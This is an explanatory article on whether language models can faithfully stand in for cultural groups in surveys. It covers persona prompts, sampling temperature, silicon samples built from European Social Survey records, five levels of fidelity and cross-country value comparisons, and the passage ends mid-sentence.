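# Can language models faithfully stand in for cultural groups?

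## How a language model is made to answer for a group

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words come next from the words so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. When asked, it will fill in a questionnaire as a particular person, such as a Nigerian, a Black woman or a 68-year-old Catholic. A stand-in is a language model whose answers people use in place of answers from members of a group. Argyle and colleagues introduced the method to survey research in 2023, and it spread fast. By October 2026, the computer scientist Ben Recht could point to several startups and hundreds of research papers on it, though he wrote that he didn't see why anyone thinks it is a good idea (*Frontiers in Making up People*, 2026).

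Whether the answers are any good depends in part on how the model comes by them.

### From text to an answer

Training starts with an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The program works through the text in small units called tokens (a word or a piece of one) and predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers so that it would have given the actual next tokens a slightly higher probability. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It picks up whatever patterns improve its predictions, including how Catholics write and how other people write about them, without anyone telling it what Catholics believe. Given the opening lines of an interview with a Polish farmer, a base model continues roughly as such interviews do. If the prompt is only a question, the model may well produce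 five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it example answers to imitate, ask people which of two answers they prefer, and reward the model for answers that score well. Training still adjusts the model's internal numbers, but now towards answers that somebody approves of, rather than only towards likely text. The assistant ends up with something like default opinions. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and all now old, survey questions without naming any country. The answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from those of African and Islamic ones. One model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave markedly more secular answers, and they thought the human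 feedback in its post-training might be partly why.

To get something other than the default, a researcher writes a persona prompt, an instruction telling the model to answer as a person with stated attributes. It can run to a page or be a couple of words long, like the identity "Chinese, Buddhist" in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026). The prompt adds text for the model to predict from, and the model answers with what tends to follow such a description. The model itself does not change.

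The model's immediate output is a set of probabilities, from which the software then draws. Suppose the question is how worried the persona is about climate change, and suppose (treating each option as a single token) that the model assigns 2% to "not at all", 8% to "not very", 30% to "somewhat", 50% to "very" and 10% to "extremely". The software picks one option at random with those odds. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw. At temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they again add up to one:

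$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, "very worried" rises from 50% to about 70% and "not at all" falls almost to zero. At 2, "very worried" drops to about 35% and "not at all" rises to 7%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most likely option, so a researcher who asks the same persona a hundred times gets the same answer each time.

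The 50% describes the model's next word, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it matches the share of such people who are very worried. A researcher can make the apparent disagreement grow or shrink by changing a sampling setting that has no counterpart in the population. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, avoided repeated draws for this reason. They asked each model to state directly what percentage of a country's adults would choose each option, ran every query ten times, and averaged the stated percentages. They cite earlier work in which distributions stated this way came closer to human opinion than either repeated draws or the model's token probabilities. Researchers more commonly get a spread of answers by varying the persona.

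### One silicon sample from start to finish

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a model produces under many persona prompts, meant to resemble a human sample. Suchecki and Florès built one in October 2026 and printed the whole prompt in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), so theirs is a good one to follow.

Suchecki and Florès began with real people who had answered the European Social Survey (ESS), a standard questionnaire on social and political attitudes given to random samples of residents across Europe. They drew 500 respondents from each of the 28 countries in the survey's eleventh round, 14,000 in all, and took 31 facts about each person from the survey file: the country, nine circumstances such as age, schooling and health, and the person's own ratings of 21 values, such as being rich, following rules and caring for nature.

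Suchecki and Florès next wrote each record out as a persona. The prompt first tells the model it is role-playing as a consumer, then lists the attributes. The wording comes from market research, though the questions concern politics and society. The printed example is a 47-year-old Polish woman who lives in a town or small city, has 14 years of education, does paid work and is "coping on present income". Every label comes from the survey file. They did not let a model write or embellish the descriptions, because that might have made the model's own answers easier to predict from them.

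Some information is still lost when a record becomes a persona. The Polish woman's entry for whether she ever had children living in her household reads "not applicable". ESS interviewers ask this only of people with no children at home, so her label means she lives with children now. The prompt doesn't explain this, and about a third of the 14,000 personas have the same label.

After the persona, the prompt gave the survey question, its answer options and an instruction to return one option word for word. Each request contained one persona and one question, and the model could not see earlier requests, so it could not use a persona's previous answers to keep later ones consistent. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, each gave 210,000 answers across 15 questions. Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini at temperature zero. They could not set the temperature for GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model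 that works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers, because OpenAI offers no temperature setting for that series.

A small program then matched each reply to a listed option and converted it to the survey's numeric code. It failed on 18 of Gemini's answers and one of GPT-5-mini's.

The last step is to tally the answers and compare them with the survey. The simplest method compares the share of the 500 Polish personas that chose each option with the share of the 500 Polish respondents who did. Since each persona was based on an identifiable person, Suchecki and Florès could also check each synthetic answer against what that person had told the interviewer. The two checks can disagree, because a sample can get the national percentages right while assigning the answers to the wrong people.

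Other teams make different choices at nearly every step. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, give the model up to three of the persona's earlier answers before each new question, so that later answers can depend on earlier ones. They also shuffle the order of questions and attributes, and rotate three phrasings of the instruction and three of the persona. Suchecki and Florès kept one fixed order throughout, and they concede that their results may partly reflect it. Human surveys are also sensitive to wording and order, but re-interviewing 14,000 people with the questions rearranged is much harder than rerunning a silicon sample. A researcher using a silicon sample could therefore keep rearranging the questions until the results look right.

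### Survey substitute and value proxy

People use stand-ins to answer two different questions, and evidence that settles one of them may say little about the other.

A survey substitute estimates what a group of people would say if somebody asked them. Pollsters, market researchers, political campaigns and social scientists use it. Kumagae and Kaneko list its uses as estimating the spread of opinion, testing a questionnaire before paying for fieldwork, and probing the reactions of groups that are hard to recruit. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes focus groups offered to campaigns in the 2026 American midterms, made up of hundreds or thousands of simulated voters with whatever mix of ages, religions and regions the campaign specifies.

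Much of the appeal of using a model is that it costs less than surveying people. Fewer people respond to surveys than used to, so pollsters have to approach more of them. AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by a machine-learning researcher, reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, recruits by letter from randomly chosen home addresses and pays its panel members an average of $11 a survey. Its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, explains in Pew's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* that this labour makes good polls expensive, but that Pew still interviews only real people. A model returns its answers within minutes, for a small fraction of the price.

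The argument that models can stand in for hard-to-reach groups is weaker than the argument from cost. A group that seldom answers surveys may also write little of the text a model learns from, which would make the stand-in least reliable for the groups where buyers most want it. Pew's own experiment gives some support for this concern. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested digital twins, simulated respondents that each draw on extensive data about one real person, and found them especially prone to error for some groups, including Black adults and Republicans.

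Recht also distinguishes forecasting from measurement, which helps in judging a substitute for surveys. A forecast concerns something that will happen, such as a count of ballots, and a forecaster may use any method that works, even one that involves talking to nobody. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists now and can be quantified, and public opinion is such a thing, though an elusive one. Recht, a critic of silicon samples, calls language models excellent at prediction and places the academic disputes in measurement.

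The other question is "what does this culture value?" A model's answers become a value proxy when someone treats them as a statement of what a country or group values, without new data from its members. The users here are more often policy analysts and the people who build or audit AI systems. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, say that officials increasingly use models to draft policies, summarise documents and check compliance. They worry that a model's default values may influence this work when it should reflect the population in question. Their basic remedy is to put the sentence "You are a citizen of X" before the question.

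One item asks how happy "you" are, from 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy), and the model, at temperature zero, returns one digit. Eren and colleagues average over a few rewordings of the persona, but the persona is still a citizen with no specified age, income or religion. A 2 counts as the whole country's answer in a value proxy, whereas in a survey substitute it would be one respondent's among thousands. Analysts use value proxies partly for speed and cost, as with survey substitutes, but also because they lack an alternative. An analyst who has to finish a document this afternoon won't commission a survey in Jordan.

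### The surveys and the map

To test either use, researchers need human answers for comparison. Besides the ESS, they often use two surveys. The American National Election Studies (ANES) have surveyed American citizens before and after every presidential election since 1948, according to the Center for Political Studies' *A Visual History of the American National Election Studies*. The World Values Survey (WVS) asks about religion, family, politics and morals in nearly 100 countries. It runs in successive rounds called waves and has reached more than 120 countries since 1981, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*.

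The WVS is the usual yardstick for value proxies. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for instance, uses 101 of its questions to compare four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with people in thirteen countries. The paper uses the survey's seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. An eighth began in January 2024, but most tests of 2026 models compare their answers with those people gave several years earlier.

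Many studies reduce the WVS further, to the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised. It places each country on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top, and reflects how much weight people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left, which give priority to economic and physical security, to self-expression values on the right, which include tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the horizontal axis differently, as people's freedom from obligations to kin in planning their lives. Some disagreement over what the axes mean is unsurprising, because they are statistical summaries of survey answers and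 their names are interpretations.

Ten indicators go into the map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists them: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is, national pride, a choice among national goals, and an index of how far people prize independence in children over obedience and faith. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. To place a model on the map, a researcher puts the same ten items to it, scores the answers the same way, and measures the straight-line distance to the country it was imitating:

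$$d = \sqrt{(x_{\text{model}} - x_{\text{country}})^2 + (y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{country}})^2}$$

A small *d* means that the model is close to the national average. It does not measure how much the country's people differ from one another. Distances from different studies are not directly comparable, because Eren and colleagues derive their axes from the correlations among the items, whereas Daryani and colleagues give the components of each axis equal weight.

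### Why anthropology comes into it

Anthropologists have been describing groups to outsiders for well over a century, usually after living with the people concerned for a year or more, and they have been unusually frank in recording their mistakes. Ethnographers have treated a few talkative informants as representative of a whole village, sorted what they saw into categories their hosts would not have recognised, and described a changing society as though it had always stood still. Checking facts was not enough to expose these mistakes, because some of the accounts got many facts right. A model that comes close to a survey average could fail in the same ways. It is in one respect worse placed than an ethnographer, because it has never lived among the people it describes. It works from text written partly by members of the group and partly by outsiders, in proportions that developers seldom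 publish. Members of the groups that anthropologists wrote about have sometimes read the books and objected in print, and anthropologists learned a good deal from their objections.

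## What a faithful stand-in would have to match

Fidelity is the degree to which a stand-in's answers match the answers that members of the group would give. How much has to match depends on what the answers are for. A campaign that wants to know how many Catholics support a law needs only a percentage. A sociologist who wants to know which Catholics support it, and what else they believe, needs a good deal more. Researchers have tested stand-ins at five levels, roughly in order of difficulty:

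1. The overall average: the simulated population gives the same mean answer, or the same percentages, as the real one.
2. The answers of each subgroup: simulated young women, for example, spread over the options as real young women do.
3. The links between answers: churchgoers are as likely to oppose abortion in the simulated data as in the human data.
4. The set of whole respondents: the completed questionnaires, taken person by person, resemble those of real people.
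5. The individual: a persona built from one person's record answers as that person did.

A stand-in that matched every individual perfectly would also pass the other four tests, but one that matched only the group's average could fail all the rest. When the match to individuals is imperfect, a model can get better at guessing their answers while describing the group less accurately. Suppose 70% of a group favour a law and the model answers "favour" for every member. It is right about 70% of the individuals, compared with 58% on average if it had answered "favour" at random 70% of the time. But it puts the group's support at 100%.

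### Algorithmic fidelity

In their 2023 paper, Argyle and colleagues called the property they were after algorithmic fidelity. They meant the extent to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in particular human groups. They proposed four criteria:

- People cannot tell the generated answers from human ones (a "social science Turing test", after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a person).
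- A reader can work out the persona's main attributes from the answers (backward continuity).
- The answers follow naturally from the persona's description in content and tone (forward continuity).
- The relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour match those in comparable human data (pattern correspondence).

They tested GPT-3, a base model from 2020. In one experiment, GPT-3 and real Americans each listed a few words to describe Democrats and Republicans. Readers judged GPT-3's lists to be human-written about as often as the real ones, a little over 60% of the time. In another, GPT-3 predicted the votes of people who had answered the ANES election surveys between 2012 and 2020. Its predictions matched their actual votes about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. (Verasight sells surveys of human panels,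 so it has a commercial interest in synthetic polls failing, but this result favours synthetic polls.) The 90% is less remarkable than it sounds, because the personas given to GPT-3 included party identification and ideology, and most American partisans vote for their own party.

Three of the four criteria depend on how a reader judges an answer, and a reader who shares a stereotype will find a stereotyped answer convincing. Backward continuity may even reward unrealistic answers. Real people's answers often reveal little about who they are, since many young people hold views more common among the old, and many Catholics disagree with their bishops. A stand-in whose every answer gives away the persona's age or religion would therefore meet this criterion better than a real sample. Only pattern correspondence requires a comparison with a population, and most later tests are versions of it.

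### Averages and forecasts

In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues published a sceptical reply, which Verasight cites for showing that synthetic answers vary far less than real ones. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model now long superseded, the attributes of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020. The model answered thirty times for each person, rating sixteen groups and parties, including Republicans and Muslims, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

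The model matched the human averages fairly well. It ranked the groups from coldest to warmest in largely the same order as the human respondents did, and every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human one. (The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their mean.) This is a loose test, because people disagree so much on these questions that one standard deviation is around 20 points.

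The averages also changed for reasons unrelated to the population. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April and July 2023. OpenAI had updated the model in between, and in July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. Later researchers changed only the order in which the prompt listed facts about a respondent, and headline estimates shifted by double digits.

Making models more consistent wouldn't be enough to make them faithful. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research network's blog, describes an experiment in which Jahn and colleagues surveyed people about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples could reproduce their own earlier results very well without coming equally close to the three human samples. A researcher who reruns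 a synthetic sample and gets the same answer has therefore learned little about whether the answer is right.

The best evidence in favour of stand-ins also concerns averages. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts and compare each group's average answers. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the American participants in 70 such experiments. In the version they circulated in 2024, the simulated and actual effects correlated at 0.85 across 476 comparisons, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. For unpublished studies that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

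This is a real success, and memorization does not explain it. A charity choosing among ten appeals could reasonably use such a model to decide which three to test on people. But an experimental effect is a difference between two averages, so a model can predict it well while getting both averages wrong by the same amount. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, since doubling all of them would leave it unchanged.

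Memory is a more serious worry for ordinary poll questions, because the press reports the answers to the popular ones every week. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports tests of a system called THESEUS, which came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 points to 6.7. Adding respondents reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias they all share.

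The American midterm elections of November 2026 offered a test on results that no model could have read. (They were awkward for everyone: Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, counted synthetic surveys themselves among the difficulties.) Verasight simulated 14 Senate races with GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model. It drew 1,000 personas for each state from a very detailed breakdown of the population, which it had adjusted to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. The model then gave each persona's probability of voting for each side. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day:

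| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is a root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large misses, and Verasight worked from preliminary returns. The polls beat the personas by only one race and about two points, in a comparison run by a company that sells human surveys. The personas did respectably for a method that interviews nobody, although Verasight built them partly from data on voters and Pew respondents.

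*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated the 2026 House elections using personas with invented biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The personas favoured the Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Verasight's Senate forecasts had leaned too far towards the Republicans. The races and benchmarks differ, so the two errors aren't strictly comparable. But because they run in opposite directions, a user has no obvious correction to apply, such as subtracting a fixed number of points.

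### Groups and the spread inside them

An overall average can be accurate because errors in different groups cancel. In the thermometer experiment, simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. The gaps were 10 to 20 points, but they largely disappeared when Bisbee and colleagues averaged across the parties.

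Pew found something similar in September 2026, with newer methods. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026) compared AI-generated survey data with high-quality polls of real people. The synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and they made some answers look almost universal.

Models sometimes understate group differences rather than exaggerate them. In Verasight's tests of THESEUS, the error was 6.6 points overall but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because each party's simulated answers were too close to an even split. In the Senate forecasts, GPT-6-sol mostly got the direction of demographic divides right but understated their size. It did worst on young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. How researchers score answers may explain some of the disagreement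 between studies. Recording only a model's most likely answer turns a 60% lean into unanimity, whereas Verasight kept the probabilities in its Senate test.

The models' errors also vary by topic. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on subjects from health to crime. The models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Ratto also tried a deliberately crude alternative, giving every group the survey's average answer, and it was more accurate than the models' tailored answers. This comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since the average comes from human data that a buyer of synthetic answers may not have. Still, anyone who has the average would do better to use it for every group than to ask a model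 what each group thinks.

To see what exaggeration and near-unanimity do to a set of answers, it helps to split their variance (the square of the standard deviation) into two parts. If group *g* makes up a share *p* of the population, has a mean answer of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, and the overall mean is *μ* without a subscript, then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_g p_g(\mu_g - \mu)^2}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_g p_g\sigma_g^2}_{\text{within groups}}$$

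Between-group variation measures how far the groups' means lie from the overall mean. Within-group variation measures how much members of the same group differ from one another. Dividing the between-group variation by the total variation gives the share associated with group membership.

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people, the groups average 2.8 and 3.2, each with a standard deviation of 1.0. Each mean lies 0.2 from the overall mean of 3.0, so the between-group variance is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and the within-group variance is 1.0. Group membership therefore accounts for 0.04 of the total variance of 1.04, or about 4%. A model that puts the means at 2.4 and 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, has a between-group variance of 0.36 and a within-group variance of 0.25. Group membership now accounts for about 59% of the variance,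 although the overall mean is still 3.0.

| | Group means | Standard deviation within each group | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | Group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8 and 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 4% |
| Model | 2.4 and 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 59% |
| Model with only the means wrong | 2.4 and 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Model with only the spread wrong | 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 14% |

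In caricature, a simulated answer exaggerates what sets a group apart at the expense of the question asked, which inflates the between-group part. Flattening is the loss of differences between members of the same group, which shrinks the within-group part. Either one raises group's share of the total, and together they raise it much further. Over-determination means that a persona's attributes determine the simulated answer more strongly than they determine real people's answers, as they do in all three of the model's rows here. Dispersion retention is the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one, which is 0.5 in the model's main row.

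In the example, group membership predicts people's answers much better in the model's version than in the human data. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring human group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other group 61% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. In the model's version, this happens more than 95% of the time.

Checking the total spread isn't enough, because the two distortions can offset each other. With group means of 2.11 and 3.89 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the model's total variance would be 1.04, the same as the human figure, but differences between the groups would account for 76% of it.

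These errors cause practical problems even for researchers who use a silicon sample only to plan a human survey. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a researcher would need to interview to detect a change in hostility between the parties since 2012. ChatGPT's answers made the change look larger, and the disagreement among partisans smaller, than they were in the ANES. A researcher relying on those answers would conclude that 33 interviews were enough for a 99% chance of detecting the change, while the human data imply roughly 300.

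### Links between answers

Social scientists often care less about how many people hold a view than about who holds it and what else they believe. They commonly use regression, which estimates how much answers vary with each attribute when the other attributes stay the same. For example, it can estimate how much warmer older people feel towards Christians than younger people of the same party, race and income. When Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the human and the simulated ratings, 48% of the estimates differed by more than chance would explain. In 32% of those cases the sign flipped, so an attribute that went with warmer feelings among people went with colder ones in the simulation, or the reverse. About one in seven of all the estimates therefore had the wrong sign, and a researcher with only the simulated data could not have told which ones.

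A person's attitudes also tend to be related to one another. Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how well a person's position on one issue predicts their positions on others. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, measured constraint in 28 models, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. One of their measures is the share of variation in answers that lies along a single dimension. This share would be high if everyone's views lined up from left to right, and low if people combined their opinions in many different ways. Barrie and Cerina conclude that the synthetic personas do not reproduce the structure of real people's beliefs.

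A good score for matching the links between answers can be misleading. Kumagae and Kaneko examined one such measure, which compares the correlations in human and simulated data across demographic groups. They proved that the score stays the same if each question's answers are shuffled separately among the members of a group. For example, if we shuffle the answers on religion among a hundred women in their thirties, then shuffle their answers on abortion, and so on through the questionnaire, we remove any link between one woman's faith and her view of abortion. Yet the shuffled data still get a perfect score against the originals. A generator that drew every answer independently scored 0.994 on the WVS, where one half of the human sample scored 0.995 against the other half. The measure usefully captures how groups differ, but a silicon sample can score well on it even if none of its simulated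 respondents is plausible.

### Whole respondents

Kumagae and Kaneko's own test, published in October 2026, treats each completed questionnaire as one point. They used 100 questions, so every respondent is a list of 100 answers. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers, which is zero if the two agree on everything. For each real person *u*, they find the nearest simulated respondent and write the distance as *δ*(*u*; *G*), where *G* is the set of simulated respondents. They also find the nearest other real person in the human sample *H*, at a distance of *δ*(*u*; *H*). The respondent coverage gap (RCG) is

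$$\text{RCG} = \frac{95\text{th percentile of } \delta(u; G)}{95\text{th percentile of } \delta(u; H)}$$

with both percentiles taken over the real people in *H*. The 95th percentile puts the emphasis on people whom the simulation covers badly, without letting one eccentric decide the result. An RCG of 1 means that the silicon sample comes as close to real people as a second human sample would. At 1.25, the people at the edge of its coverage are a quarter further from their nearest simulated counterpart than the corresponding distance among humans.

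Kumagae and Kaneko compared simulated and real members of the same group, such as women in their thirties, 100 of each at a time. They did this for hundreds of combinations of attributes, with American respondents from the WVS and the 2024 ANES. When they replaced the simulated respondents with a separate human sample, the RCG was 1.00 on both surveys, as it should be.

They tested six models, including GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, and compared them with three simple statistical generators. One draws each answer independently from the human percentages for that question, so a simulated respondent who is a devout churchgoer may well give an atheist's answers to other questions. A Gaussian copula keeps the same percentages and also reproduces the correlation between each pair of questions. A latent class model assumes two types of respondent, each with its own percentages.

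| | RCG on the WVS | RCG on the ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, a method that ignores how one person's answers fit together. The statistical generators had access to the answers of the people they were trying to match, and the language models did not. To account for this, Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' answers, question by question, so that they also matched the human percentages. The models' scores fell to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the WVS and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the ANES, slightly better than independent draws but still worse than the copula. This suggests that the models carry some information about which opinions go together in one person,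 but less than a table of pairwise correlations does.

Better models and fuller prompts helped somewhat. Every model improved on both surveys when the prompt included all of a persona's earlier answers instead of up to three. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat independent draws on the ANES, by at most 0.016. No model matched the copula in any setting. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test the GPT-6 models, and they tested only American samples, where the models have presumably had the most text to learn from.

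Generating more simulated respondents is easy, and a larger set is bound to contain closer matches. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, independent draws reached an RCG of 1.00, but the three models tested at that size were still at 1.09 to 1.13. If the trend continued, they would need about 500,000 to 700,000 to reach 1.00, but the gains were already slowing.

Models with similar scores failed in different ways. Kumagae and Kaneko also measured the distance in reverse, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one. Llama's respondents were unusually close, at 0.72 of the human distance on the WVS. They crowded around typical people and left the unusual ones without a match. On the ANES, respondents simulated by GPT-5.4-nano and two other models were too far away, at 1.14 to 1.21, and gave combinations of answers unlike those of anyone in the sample. A careful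 reader might spot some of these combinations. The crowding would be much harder to notice, because each questionnaire on its own could belong to a real person and the problem is that unusual people are missing.

### Individuals

A model standing in for survey respondents doesn't have to match each person's answers. Pollsters use random samples because one set of people can represent another, and Kumagae and Kaneko chose a second human sample as their standard for the same reason. Individual accuracy matters when the goal is to predict how a particular customer, voter or patient would answer. Even a flawless method would score below 100% accuracy, because people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question a few weeks later.

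Digital twins are the most direct attempt at such a match. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that they capture some of the relative differences between people but not each person's distinctive judgments. Combining many twins' answers did not cancel out the errors in Pew's 2026 experiment, and Smith and colleagues concluded that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly.

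## Countries and subgroups as units of culture

Most researchers who test whether a model can stand in for a cultural group choose a country as the group, largely because the big surveys sample by country. A value proxy depends on this choice more than a silicon sample does. An analyst who tells a model "You are a citizen of Nigeria" and records its single answer is assuming that Nigerians have one set of values, which the model can get right or wrong. Nigerians include speakers of several hundred languages and followers of two large religions, living within borders that colonial powers drew. They also share a government, a national press and much recent history, which may well make their answers alike. Researchers have measured how much a country's name changes a model's answers. Anthropologists had argued for decades before language models existed about whether such a name stands for a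 culture.

### What naming a country does to the answers

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the WVS to an early assistant made by Anthropic. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the answers became most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country did not have this effect, and the model still answered more like an American than a Russian when asked in Russian.

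An average over many questions can improve while single answers go badly wrong. One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model put 0.8% on "morally unacceptable". When the prompt named Russia, it put 73.9% there and 0.5% on "morally acceptable". In the survey, 42.1% of Russians chose "acceptable" and about 31% chose "unacceptable", about the same share as among Americans. The model therefore added a national difference in the share choosing "unacceptable" that was not in the survey.

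In a 2023 study, Tao and colleagues also found a Western default in OpenAI's models. They tried a similar remedy, telling each model to answer as an average person from a named country. With GPT-4 and its two successors, this brought the answers closer to the country's place on the Inglehart–Welzel map for 71% to 81% of countries and territories. For the rest, it didn't help or made the match worse.

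Newer models respond to a country's name too, but by how much depends on the wording. Wedgwood and colleagues, in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put their 101 WVS questions to four models in thirteen pairings of a language with a country, such as Arabic with Jordan. Each question came in four versions. One was simply in the local language. The others added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan" or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" They scored each prompt by how much closer it brought the model to the human answers:

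$$\text{gain} = d(B, H) - d(R, H)$$

Here *B* is the model's answer in English with no country mentioned, *R* is its answer to the prompt under test, *H* is the spread of human answers, and *d* is a distance that ranges from 0 to 1. A negative gain means the prompt moved the model's answer further from those of the people it was supposed to match.

| Gain | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
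|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so telling a model to answer as a Jordanian or a Kenyan closed between 6% and 16% of the gap. Asking it to predict how such a person would answer closed up to 21%. (Gemini's score excludes the roughly one-fifth of its answers that were refusals or hedges.) Three of the four models did better with the prediction prompt than with the persona prompt, which counts somewhat against persona prompting.

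These figures make the models look worse than they are. Each model gave one answer per question and prompt, and the score compares that answer with the answers of a whole population. If a country splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, even the best single answer is 0.4 away. No prompt could therefore have closed the whole gap.

The gains were largest for Jordan, Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. For Qwen, naming any of the last three in the prediction prompt made the answers worse. The models improved most on religion and least on democracy and trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 ranked the thirteen countries roughly correctly by religiosity, but it missed the unusually high institutional trust that Chinese respondents reported and predicted much more trust among Indians than they expressed. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models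 retrieve a coarse picture of a country, which helps when the country differs from the English-speaking default in large and well-known ways.

A country can gain a lot because the model started far away from it, so Jordan's gain doesn't show that models now simulate it well. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) measured the remaining error instead of the improvement, and found Jordan, Egypt and Iraq among the countries that models simulate least accurately. The study divided WVS respondents from 59 countries into 2,420 subpopulations, each defined by country and two of gender, age, education and income, such as young Ethiopians with high incomes. Nine open models then gave probabilities for the options on 160 questions. Accuracy was one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of percentages differ,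 so 1 would be a perfect match.

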